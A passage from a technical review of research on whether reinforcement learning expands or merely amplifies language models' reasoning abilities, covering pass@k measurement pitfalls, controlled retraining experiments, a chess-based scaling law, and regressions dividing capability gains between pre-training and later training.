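The same study weakens the evidence for the opposite view. Chen Yang counts two curves as crossing only if the RL-trained model is clearly ahead at some smaller $k$ and clearly behind at a larger one, allowing for chance in the choice of problems. He tested nine public RL-trained models under ordinary token limits, including four from Yue and colleagues' study. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did once he corrected for testing several models. In the 32,000-token test, two 7-billion-parameter models showed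 no clear loss at any $k$ up to 128, and one of them stayed ahead throughout.

Most of ProRL's loss came from a few problems. On 33 of the 1,060 problems, its starting model succeeded at least once and the ProRL model never did. The difference at $k=128$ implies that the ProRL model solved 11 problems that its starting model never did. RL can also affect equally difficult problems in opposite ways. The starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems it no longer solved, it usually settled on a single wrong answer.

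Chen Yang trained one small base model in five ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. Beyond about $k=200$ attempts per problem, all four RL-trained versions solved fewer problems than the base. At $k=4096$, they solved 10 to 17 fewer, while a version fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more. These differences are less than one percentage point, whereas one of the RL-trained versions had gained 23 points at $k=1$. RL greatly improved the model's success on the first attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve within 4,096 attempts.

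*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) divides the pass@1 gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the tokens run out, reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model finishes, and reach is the net gain on problems that the model, either before or after RL, finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. On physics problems, 20 released RL-trained models gained an average of 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. No model gained more than 2.1 points from reach on any of four test sets.

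Eight attempts are few, so Shan Yang followed up 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. After the starting models made more attempts and the solutions were read, five still counted as real gains. The strict definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens even once, and counts those gains as finishing or reliability. Counting these problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise reach to 6.7 points for the later ProRL model, which trained with a short token limit.

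All 20 starting models were already reasoning models, and many had been trained on R1's solutions. ProRL also started from a distilled model. If RL only amplifies an ability such a model already had, that doesn't show the ability came from pre-training, since it may have come from the RL that produced R1.

Experiments that start from an ordinary base model avoid this problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at $k=1$ and $k=32$ when RL starts directly from a pre-training checkpoint.

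### Agents and long tasks

The evidence for expansion is stronger when the model uses tools over many turns. Tests must then limit both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of turns in each attempt, $T$. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both and finds that RL enlarged the set of solvable tasks when a task required the model to combine results from several searches. The improvement came from reasoning about the results rather than from finding them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that RL let the model solve more tasks, mainly because it got better at keeping a long task going and recovering from errors. The RL model's advantage shrank or reversed when few turns were allowed.

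RL can appear to add a new ability even if it teaches no new step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the base gets each one right half the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The base then succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its pass@128 is about 0.01%. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL has only amplified steps the base could already do, but the model looks as if it has a new ability when tested on the whole task. The dispute over mathematics problems may therefore have little bearing on agents, which developers now use much of their RL to train.

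### What can distort the test

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had reached the right answer on six problems they could judge, and on five of those at least one solution was valid. The RL-trained model had at least one valid solution on four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but the sample is tiny. Guessing is less of a concern with programming problems because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

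The token limit can change the result. Chen Yang ran one RL-trained model and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. The curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, appeared to cross at 16,000 though the evidence was weak, and clearly crossed at 32,000. At the 8,000-token limit, the starting model ran out of tokens in 31% of attempts and the RL-trained model in 12%, so the comparison favoured RL.

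No finite number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. At the 95% confidence level, a model that fails 128 times could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, and one that fails eight times could have a rate as high as 31%. Small sets of problems also cause errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bases its conclusion that RL does not expand ability partly on a drop in Qwen3-14B's pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which means the model solved 19 of 30 problems instead of 20.

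Adding problems usually helps more than adding attempts per problem. In one of Chen Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each gave an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each, the same total number of attempts, gave only 49%. The problems also have to be hard enough for the base model. If its pass@256 is already 96%, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B on one popular mathematics test, there is almost no room to measure an expansion from RL.

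RL tends to make a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, which makes it choose less likely tokens more often, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its results at large $k$ improved slightly but stayed below the base's, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

Even a perfectly measured pass@k is a poor guide to usefulness. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries, but that doesn't help a user who can't recognise the correct answer. Even if a program can check the answers, the user still has to pay for all the failed attempts. Going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten is a large practical advance, even if it counts as amplification under the test.

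### When RL amplifies and when it expands

Qu expects the result of RL to depend on the state of the base model, so she measures two things before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take. Together they define three regimes.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | What RL should do |
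|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Make existing solutions more likely |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing | Fail until other training supplies the missing step |

If a model produces complete solutions but fails the tests of individual steps, Qu treats the measurements as suspect. The model may be using a different method, a memorised answer or a shortcut.

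Qu's experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, with each kind used at least once. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same RL. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after RL.

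| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 50% | 0 → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18 → 48% | 63 → 99% | 7 → 32% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89 → 100% | 99 → 100% | 53 → 97% |

The same RL can thus look like expansion or amplification, depending on how many combined examples the model saw in supervised training. After 100 combined examples, RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 by 30 points. After 300, pass@64 had little room to improve, and the larger gain was in pass@1, which rose from 75% to 99%. Without combined examples, RL did not improve either Qwen model. Much of the final score therefore came from the interaction between supervised training and RL.

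Gemma was an exception, because RL worked on it even though it had failed every attempt at the new problems beforehand. Its logs showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were enough for RL to start from, but the test on the new problems did not detect them because it used different problems.

Another result counts against the second measurement. Some models had practised only one operation separately but had also seen 300 combined examples. They failed almost every test of the other operation but used it correctly in some full solutions, and RL improved them. Qu accepts that she has not shown that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. She also has no principled way to choose the boundaries between regimes. Even listing the steps would be difficult for real mathematics or software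 tasks, which can have many valid solutions. Her experiments do not show which regime frontier models are in.

### Running the test and reading the result

1. Compare the RL-trained model with the exact model from which its RL began. Record whether that model had already learned from another reasoning model. If so, also test the earlier pre-trained base.
2. Choose at least a thousand problems, none of them in either model's training data, with answers that are hard to guess. Check that the starting model leaves enough of them unsolved at the largest $k$.
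3. Raise the token limit until both models almost always finish. For agents, set a limit on turns as well, and repeat the test with a higher one.
4. Fix the largest $k$ in advance and draw at least that many attempts per problem from each model. Try several temperatures on separate problems first, and use the best one for each model.
5. Plot the difference in pass@k, with an uncertainty range that covers the whole curve and reflects the choice of problems.
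6. List the problems that only one model solved. Give the other model several times as many new attempts at them, and read a sample of the correct solutions.

| Result at $k=1$ | Result at the largest $k$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model ahead | No clear difference, with a narrow uncertainty range | RL mainly amplified solutions the starting model could already produce |
| RL-trained model ahead | Starting model clearly ahead | RL amplified some solutions and made others rarer |
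| RL-trained model ahead | RL-trained model ahead, and its new successes survive step 6 | RL expanded what the model can solve within this number of attempts |
| RL-trained model ahead | RL-trained model ahead, but the gap is still closing | Undecided; repeat with a larger $k$ |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | This RL run did not help; check whether any training attempts earned a reward |

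When RL expands the set of whole tasks a model can solve, it may have done so by amplifying the model's existing ability at the individual steps, so the analyst should test the steps separately where possible. RL's measured gain at $k=1$ is the same under any of these interpretations. An analyst who finds amplification should still credit RL with that gain, and add that it depended on solutions the starting model could already produce.

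## Retraining small models with one stage changed at a time

Finished models usually differ in pre-training text, RL tasks and training methods, and outsiders seldom know the details. If RL adds more to the newer of two models, the cause could be a larger network, more pre-training text, or a small amount of worked mathematics in that text. A researcher can find out which by training models from scratch, changing the contents of one stage and repeating everything else. Any difference in the final scores beyond chance then comes from that change.

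Researchers can also train the combinations that companies leave out, such as a small-scale equivalent of GPT-4.5's base with o3's later training. This takes little compute with small models. In a chess experiment described below, 2,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. But these models are far smaller than commercial ones and mostly learn a narrow subject.

### What RL needs from pre-training

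In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs. Each node in a graph is a quantity, such as the number of elephants in a zoo, and the links show which other quantities are needed to calculate it. Problems that take more operations are harder. The same graph can become a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival, so the researchers could vary difficulty and setting separately. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the graph, so a lucky guess at the final answer didn't count.

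In one experiment, the base model learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations, and copies of it then went through RL on problems of different difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model had seen, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. When the RL problems were too easy or far too hard, the reward stopped rising during training. Whether the same algorithm sharpened or expanded the model's abilities therefore depended on the difficulty of the problems.

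Another experiment changed only the pre-training text. Every base model saw zoo problems of all lengths. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text, and all of them had two operations, the fewest possible. All the base models then received the same RL, half on zoo problems and half on school problems, with up to 20 operations. At 0% and 0.1%, RL failed to teach the models to solve school problems. At 1%, it worked even on school problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. The gain therefore required both the RL and a small amount of relevant pre-training text.

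The 1% threshold also depends on what the examples contain. In one variation, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pre-training text but covered all lengths, and the skill transferred even when the RL data included no school problems. In another, two-operation school problems again made up 1% of the pre-training text, and the team varied the share of school problems in the RL data. The skill transferred little when that share was 1% or less, but at 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

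All these models trained on 10 billion tokens, so the experiments can't show whether the threshold depends on the share of relevant text or the amount. If it depends on the amount, the threshold is 100 million tokens, which is 1% of this corpus but only 0.001% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Frontier models would then have seen enough text on almost any common subject, and RL would rarely fail for lack of exposure.

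A better base model can raise the final score while reducing the measured gain from RL. When Zhang and colleagues put more of the harder problems into pre-training, scores rose both before and after RL, but beyond a certain point RL added less. RL's largest gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations, more than 22 points in pass@128, came when harder problems made up 20% of the pre-training text. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same arithmetic task to test whether RL on final answers teaches models to solve longer problems than they met in pre-training, and concludes that it does so only with the right data.

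*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* looks at the same dependence with ordinary text. The researchers pre-trained their main model, which had a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They saved copies during pre-training and ran RL on each until it stopped improving. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the GSM8K school maths problems in one attempt before RL and about 18% after it. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though RL alone used no worked solutions.

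The result at 4 billion tokens shows that RL can work that early, but it doesn't show that RL works reliably. The 18% comes from a successful run, and between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when they started from a different random seed. At the corpus's average mix, 4 billion tokens also include about 800 million tokens of mathematics, eight times the amount in Zhang and colleagues' 1% condition. A model trained on typical web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens before RL could improve it.

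On harder competition problems, RL alone scored lower than SFT followed by RL. The researchers tried two changes to pre-training. A network with four times as many parameters, trained on the same text, scored higher before and after RL, but RL added no more than it had to the smaller model. When they instead kept the original network and added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning, RL added much more and matched SFT. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the larger network quadrupled pre-training compute, while the extra text raised it by 20%. The amount of pre-training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much RL will add.

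### A scaling law for chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to quantify the link between pre-training and RL. Human games are plentiful, a program can check every move, and 81 tokens are enough to write down any game. The team pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to list possible continuations before choosing a move, then applied RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

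From 36 RL runs on models with 20 to 680 million parameters, they fitted this law:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

- $R$ is the share of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves in one attempt.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pre-training tokens.
- $L$ is the pre-training loss on games held out of training.
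- $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL, in arithmetic operations, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$.
- $f$ is the score the model reaches after the reference amount of RL.
- $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The two functions have simple forms:

$$f(L)=0.0314+129.85\,e^{-12.85L}\qquad g(N,T)=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}N$$

The team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. The value of $b$ stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, while $c$ ranged from 0.004 to 0.014. With ten times more pre-training text, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore about 1.7 points larger. Making the network ten times larger raises that gain by less, between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

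A better base model thus scores higher after a given amount of RL and improves faster as RL continues. The models' loss has a rank correlation of −0.99 with their scores after the reference amount of RL, but it predicts their scores before RL less closely.

Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve for the score before RL, which makes it possible to divide a gain between the stages. Take two bases with losses of 0.55 and 0.50. Their fitted curves give these scores:

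| Pre-training loss | Before RL | After $10^{20}$ operations of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |

The total gain is 18 points, from 6% to 24%. The better base adds 4 points without RL and 10 with it, while RL adds 8 points to the weaker base and 14 to the better one. The interaction is 6 points, a third of the gain. Pre-training's share is 22% if it is counted before RL and 56% if it is counted after, and the Shapley split averages these to 39%. By chance, these shares match those in the invented example that introduced the method. The curve for scores before RL fits much less tightly than $f$, so the size of the interaction is uncertain.

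To check whether the pattern holds outside chess, the team pre-trained a language model of about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical. They saved 14 copies at different points in pre-training and applied the same SFT and RL to each. Copies with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and copies trained on more text improved faster. But all the copies came from one network and one corpus, so loss fell as the amount of text rose, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also did not test whether the chess findings on network size and the best division of a budget hold outside chess.

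### The best division of a training budget

Shen and colleagues also used the law to estimate how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and RL. For each budget and network size, they searched for the split with the highest predicted score, then found the budget at which each size first became the best choice. At that budget, RL's best share rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Splits fairly far from the best one scored nearly as well, so the upward trend is better supported than any particular percentage.

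RL's best share rises because pre-training runs into diminishing returns. The team modelled the loss as

$$L(N,T)=0.412+\frac{k_N}{N^{0.40}}+\frac{k_T}{T^{0.68}}$$

where $k_N$ and $k_T$ are constants. For a network of fixed size, doubling the text removes about 38% of the last term, and the next doubling removes 38% of what is left. In ordinary language the exponent on $T$ is about 0.28, so a doubling removes only about 18%. More text therefore keeps helping for longer. If nothing else differed, it would pay to move compute into RL later for language than for chess, and the chess percentages would be too high.

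The compute split that gives the best score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each stage. At that split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other leaves the score almost unchanged, however much each stage contributed in total.

The best split depends on the score the developer wants to maximise. The 20% to 28% range applies to solving a puzzle in one attempt. For pass@16, Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training often helped more than the same amount of RL.

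Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence when they divided a budget between mid-training and RL. Their mid-training used mostly solved problems with 11 to 14 operations. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,n\,r\,\ell$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each, and $\ell$ the length of an attempt in tokens. The factor of 5/3 accounts for the extra compute needed to generate the attempts and compare the model with a reference copy. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, RL on 102,400 problems uses as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

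At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The best mixture for pass@1 was 20% RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations and 80% RL on the longer problems. However, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longer problems with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more.

These percentages look very different from those for chess, partly because they leave out pre-training compute. A budget of 2.1 billion tokens comes on top of 10 billion tokens of pre-training, so using 80% of that budget for RL is only about 14% of all the compute.

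The best share of compute for RL may also stop rising as the total budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified learner whose progress can be calculated with equations. In pre-training, the learner finds the useful patterns in its data. In fine-tuning, it gets feedback on every step, some of it wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if every step is right, so it seldom earns one if earlier training left it weak. They found that RL's best share can rise with the total budget and then fall. The share is also larger when the fine-tuning data contains more errors.

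All these calculations assume that one stage ends before the next begins. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed the stages in a 124-million-parameter model trained on reasoning puzzles. It added worked solutions to the last part of pre-training and kept using them during RL. With the same total compute, this mixture reached higher pass@1 and pass@16 than training in separate stages. The best split between separate stages may therefore be worse than a mixture. Mixing the stages also makes attribution harder, because it leaves no clear base model to measure.

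### When RL narrows the range of answers

The three controlled studies seem to conflict on whether RL reduces the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports a reduction only when RL comes after SFT. Pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed SFT on the same questions, but both rose when RL started directly from the base model. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen solutions to those questions during SFT, so RL mainly refined what it had learned.

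The table adds the other two studies and the experiment by Yue and colleagues described earlier.

| Study | Training just before RL | Largest $k$ | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | Pre-training | 32 | Higher |
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | SFT on the same questions | 32 | Slightly lower |
| Shen and colleagues, larger models | SFT on reasoning traces | 16 | About the same, sometimes lower |
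| Zhang and colleagues, familiar problems | Pre-training | 128 | About the same |
| Zhang and colleagues, harder problems | Pre-training | 128 | Higher, with suitable RL problems |
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | None after the released base | 256 | Lower by 5 points |

The chess result fits the explanation that SFT causes the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the base model must also leave enough problems unsolved for RL to raise pass@128. Their models had no SFT, yet RL could not raise it on familiar problems because the base model already solved nearly all of them.

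Yue and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the first study, because both studies applied RL directly to a base model. One possible reason for the difference is that the Qwen base had already learned from worked solutions, so it may resemble a model that has had SFT. Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen models respond unusually well to RL, and that recent work attributes this to mid-training. Another possible reason is the number of attempts. In Chen Yang's experiments, RL-trained models fell behind their base only after about 200 attempts per problem, so a test that stopped at 32 would have missed this. The claim that RL narrows the range only after SFT therefore needs to be tested with many more attempts.

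The chess models also show how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat. Shen and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favoured. In one hard puzzle, the base model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. RL eventually made the correct move the most likely one, but another wrong move still had a high probability. Gains on puzzles that become solvable can therefore be offset by losses on puzzles where RL makes a wrong move more likely.

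### Extrapolating to frontier models

The chess law cannot hold at every scale, because it predicts the same gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute. The first term is limited, since loss cannot fall below 0.412 in the fitted model and $f$ therefore never exceeds about 68%. But the second term grows without limit, so with enough RL compute the law predicts that a model will solve more than 100% of the puzzles. With very little RL, the law can predict a score below the model's score before RL, and Shen and colleagues had to set a minimum to prevent this.

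They derived their straight line from the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL runs. On a logarithmic scale for compute, the slope of that curve is

$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C}=B\ln(10)\,\frac{(R-R_0)(A-R)}{A-R_0}$$

The curve is nearly flat near the starting score $R_0$ and the ceiling $A$, and steepest in between. In the earlier example, a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, with $B$ equal to 1. At that point the slope is 23 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. A straight line continuing at that slope reaches 63% at 100,000 GPU-hours, which is above the ceiling, while the curve reaches 56%. The line passes 100% at about 4 million GPU-hours.

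The team used the line because most of their runs ended before the scores levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the team to estimate a ceiling. The ten estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and base models with lower loss had higher ceilings. This suggests that pre-training also limits how high RL can raise scores, but the evidence comes from one small model size.

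The choice of puzzles matters for the same reason. On the easiest ones, the larger models already scored close to the maximum, so additional RL appeared to help them little. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this that RL works less well on stronger base models. Shen and colleagues fitted the law to harder puzzles, where the models still had room to improve.

Measuring performance in a different unit can make extrapolation more reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents by RL in two video games. Predictions of the average game score were poor. They then rated the agents with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, based on which of two agents scored higher in each game. The rating rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and predictions held for up to 100 times more compute. In one game, however, the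 best network size generally, but not always, grew with the compute budget. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment. Their agents were not language models, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports a related limit for language models, where the returns to RL depend on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute.

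The chess law's errors also grow the further it extrapolates. When Shen and colleagues left one network size out of the fit and predicted its scores, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. The largest network had 680 million parameters, only 3.4 times as many as the next largest, which had 200 million. The pre-training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models took about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly 150,000 times the largest budget in the chess pre-training experiments.

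RL's best share in chess rose by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in network size. If that continued, the best share for a model with a trillion parameters would be about 50%. The experiments did not test this figure, and in Patel and colleagues' model the trend can reverse. A flaw in the fine-tuning may also have affected the comparison between sizes. The team intended to adjust how the models track positions in longer texts, but the adjustment was not in place. Scores after fine-tuning improved once the adjustment was made, especially for smaller models.

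Frontier RL differs from these experiments in its tasks as well as its scale. Each chess puzzle has one accepted solution, which a program can check exactly, and an attempt has at most 3,072 tokens. A software agent may work for hours on a task that has several acceptable solutions. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their exponents as predictions for language models.

All three studies found, with different subjects and methods, that the gain from RL depends on what the base model has learned, so this is the finding most likely to carry over to frontier models. If RL adds more to a new frontier model than it did to the previous one, the RL itself may be no better than before. To check whether it has improved, the developer would have to run the new model's RL on the old base model.

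Loss captures only part of what a base model has learned. It predicted scores after RL very well in chess, where every model learned from the same kind of games. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of simple school problems from 0.1% to 1% was enough to make RL work on that subject, and a change that small would hardly move the average loss on the whole corpus. Loss is therefore a better guide to how two base models will respond to RL when they trained on similar text.

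## Using pre-training loss to estimate each stage's share

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with one stage changed, and they often cannot tell which models share a base. They can still compare models by pre-training loss if developers measure it before RL begins and publish it. If two finished models have bases with the same loss but one is much more capable, the extra ability must have come from something other than better text prediction, such as RL, fine-tuning or longer thinking.

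Comparing two models whose bases predict text equally well is a looser kind of same-base comparison, because the bases can be different networks. With many models, an analyst can also estimate how much ability usually increases with a given fall in loss, then use that estimate to separate the part of a gain associated with lower loss from the rest.

### The two published series

Leading companies rarely publish their pre-training losses. Pachocki released OpenAI's on 22 November 2026, although the figures help competitors see more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. The table's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心.

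| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.237 |
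| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times Fable 5.2's, but the two companies used different text and different units. The choice of text alone can produce a gap of that size. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured how many bits three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models need to store each byte of three texts.

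| Model | News from 2026 | Papal encyclical from 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The largest model needs about three times as many bits for the idiosyncratic language of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* as for news. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of bits falls by 25% on news but by only 11% on *Finnegans Wake*. An analyst should therefore compare only models from the same company.

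In both series, loss hardly changed for a long period while ability rose. The losses make it reasonable to conclude, as Don't Worry About the Vase does, that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

The period when Anthropic's pre-training loss was flat provides a rough way to divide its later gains between better base models and everything else. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 points a year, while the loss stayed at 0.279. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the unreleased November model, which scored 186.3 according to 机器之心, the AECI rose 45.8 points in 21 months and the loss fell by 0.054. If gains unrelated to loss had continued at 16 points a year, they would account for about 28 of the 45.8 points, or 61%, and better base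 models would account for the other 39%.

The pace of 16 points a year is the least reliable part of this calculation. It comes from three models, and the last of them introduced long chains of thought, a change that Anthropic could make only once. Results from two later models suggest that ability kept rising at nearly constant loss. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8, and the later Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and an AECI of 179.4. But a difference of 3.6 points is too small to give a reliable pace.

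### Ivanov's regression on open-weight models

Ivanov made the same kind of estimate with more models and a proper statistical fit. Anyone can download an open-weight base model and measure its loss, so the estimate did not depend on companies' own figures. It uses 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov took the finished model's ECI score and measured the loss of the base. The fitted equation has this form:

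$$\text{ECI}_i = a + b\,L_i + c\,t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

- $L_i$ is the base model's loss, adjusted so that it does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens.
- $t_i$ is the release date of the finished model, in years.
- $a$ is a constant.
- $b$ is the change in ECI that goes with a change in loss. It should be negative, because better predictors score higher.
- $c$ is the number of ECI points that models gain per year at a fixed loss.
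- $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. For two models with equally good bases, released a year apart, the equation therefore predicts that the newer one will score 6.9 points higher. Ivanov then needed the total rate of progress. Epoch AI's method for finding the trend in the highest scores gives 13.3 points a year for open-weight reasoning models. Dividing one by the other gives

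$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52$$

so ability at fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), but this close fit does not by itself show that the division between $b$ and $c$ is right. If every newer model had a lower loss than every older one, the regression could not separate the effect of loss from the effect of time. The wide range of model sizes makes the two effects easier to separate, because a small recent model can have a higher loss than a large older one.

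Ivanov also varied the analysis. Using only one company's models could change the result considerably, but 52% stayed within the error range in every variation. The analysis excludes one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the machine.

The other 48% is pre-training's share only if the leading models improved at fixed loss as fast as the rest. The 6.9 points are an average over all 19 models, strong and weak, whereas the 13.3 points are the trend in the highest scores. The difference between the two rates may therefore reflect which models each one covers as well as the effect of lower loss.

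### Why the gain at fixed loss is not RL's share

The 52% includes everything that improved finished models without lowering their base models' loss, such as supervised fine-tuning, distillation and longer thinking. It may also include gains from developers learning to choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

Some of the 52% may come from pre-training or mid-training. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a little relevant text can make later RL work while hardly changing the average loss. If developers of open-weight models added more worked reasoning to their base training, RL may have worked better even if the base models' loss on ordinary web text and code stayed the same.

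The figure understates RL's contribution in another respect. All 19 models are reasoning models, so $c$ measures improvement over earlier reasoning models and leaves out the large gain that the first reasoning models made over models without reasoning.

The equation also has no term for the interaction between pre-training and later training. Adding one would give

$$\text{ECI}_i = a + b\,L_i + c\,t_i + d\,L_i t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

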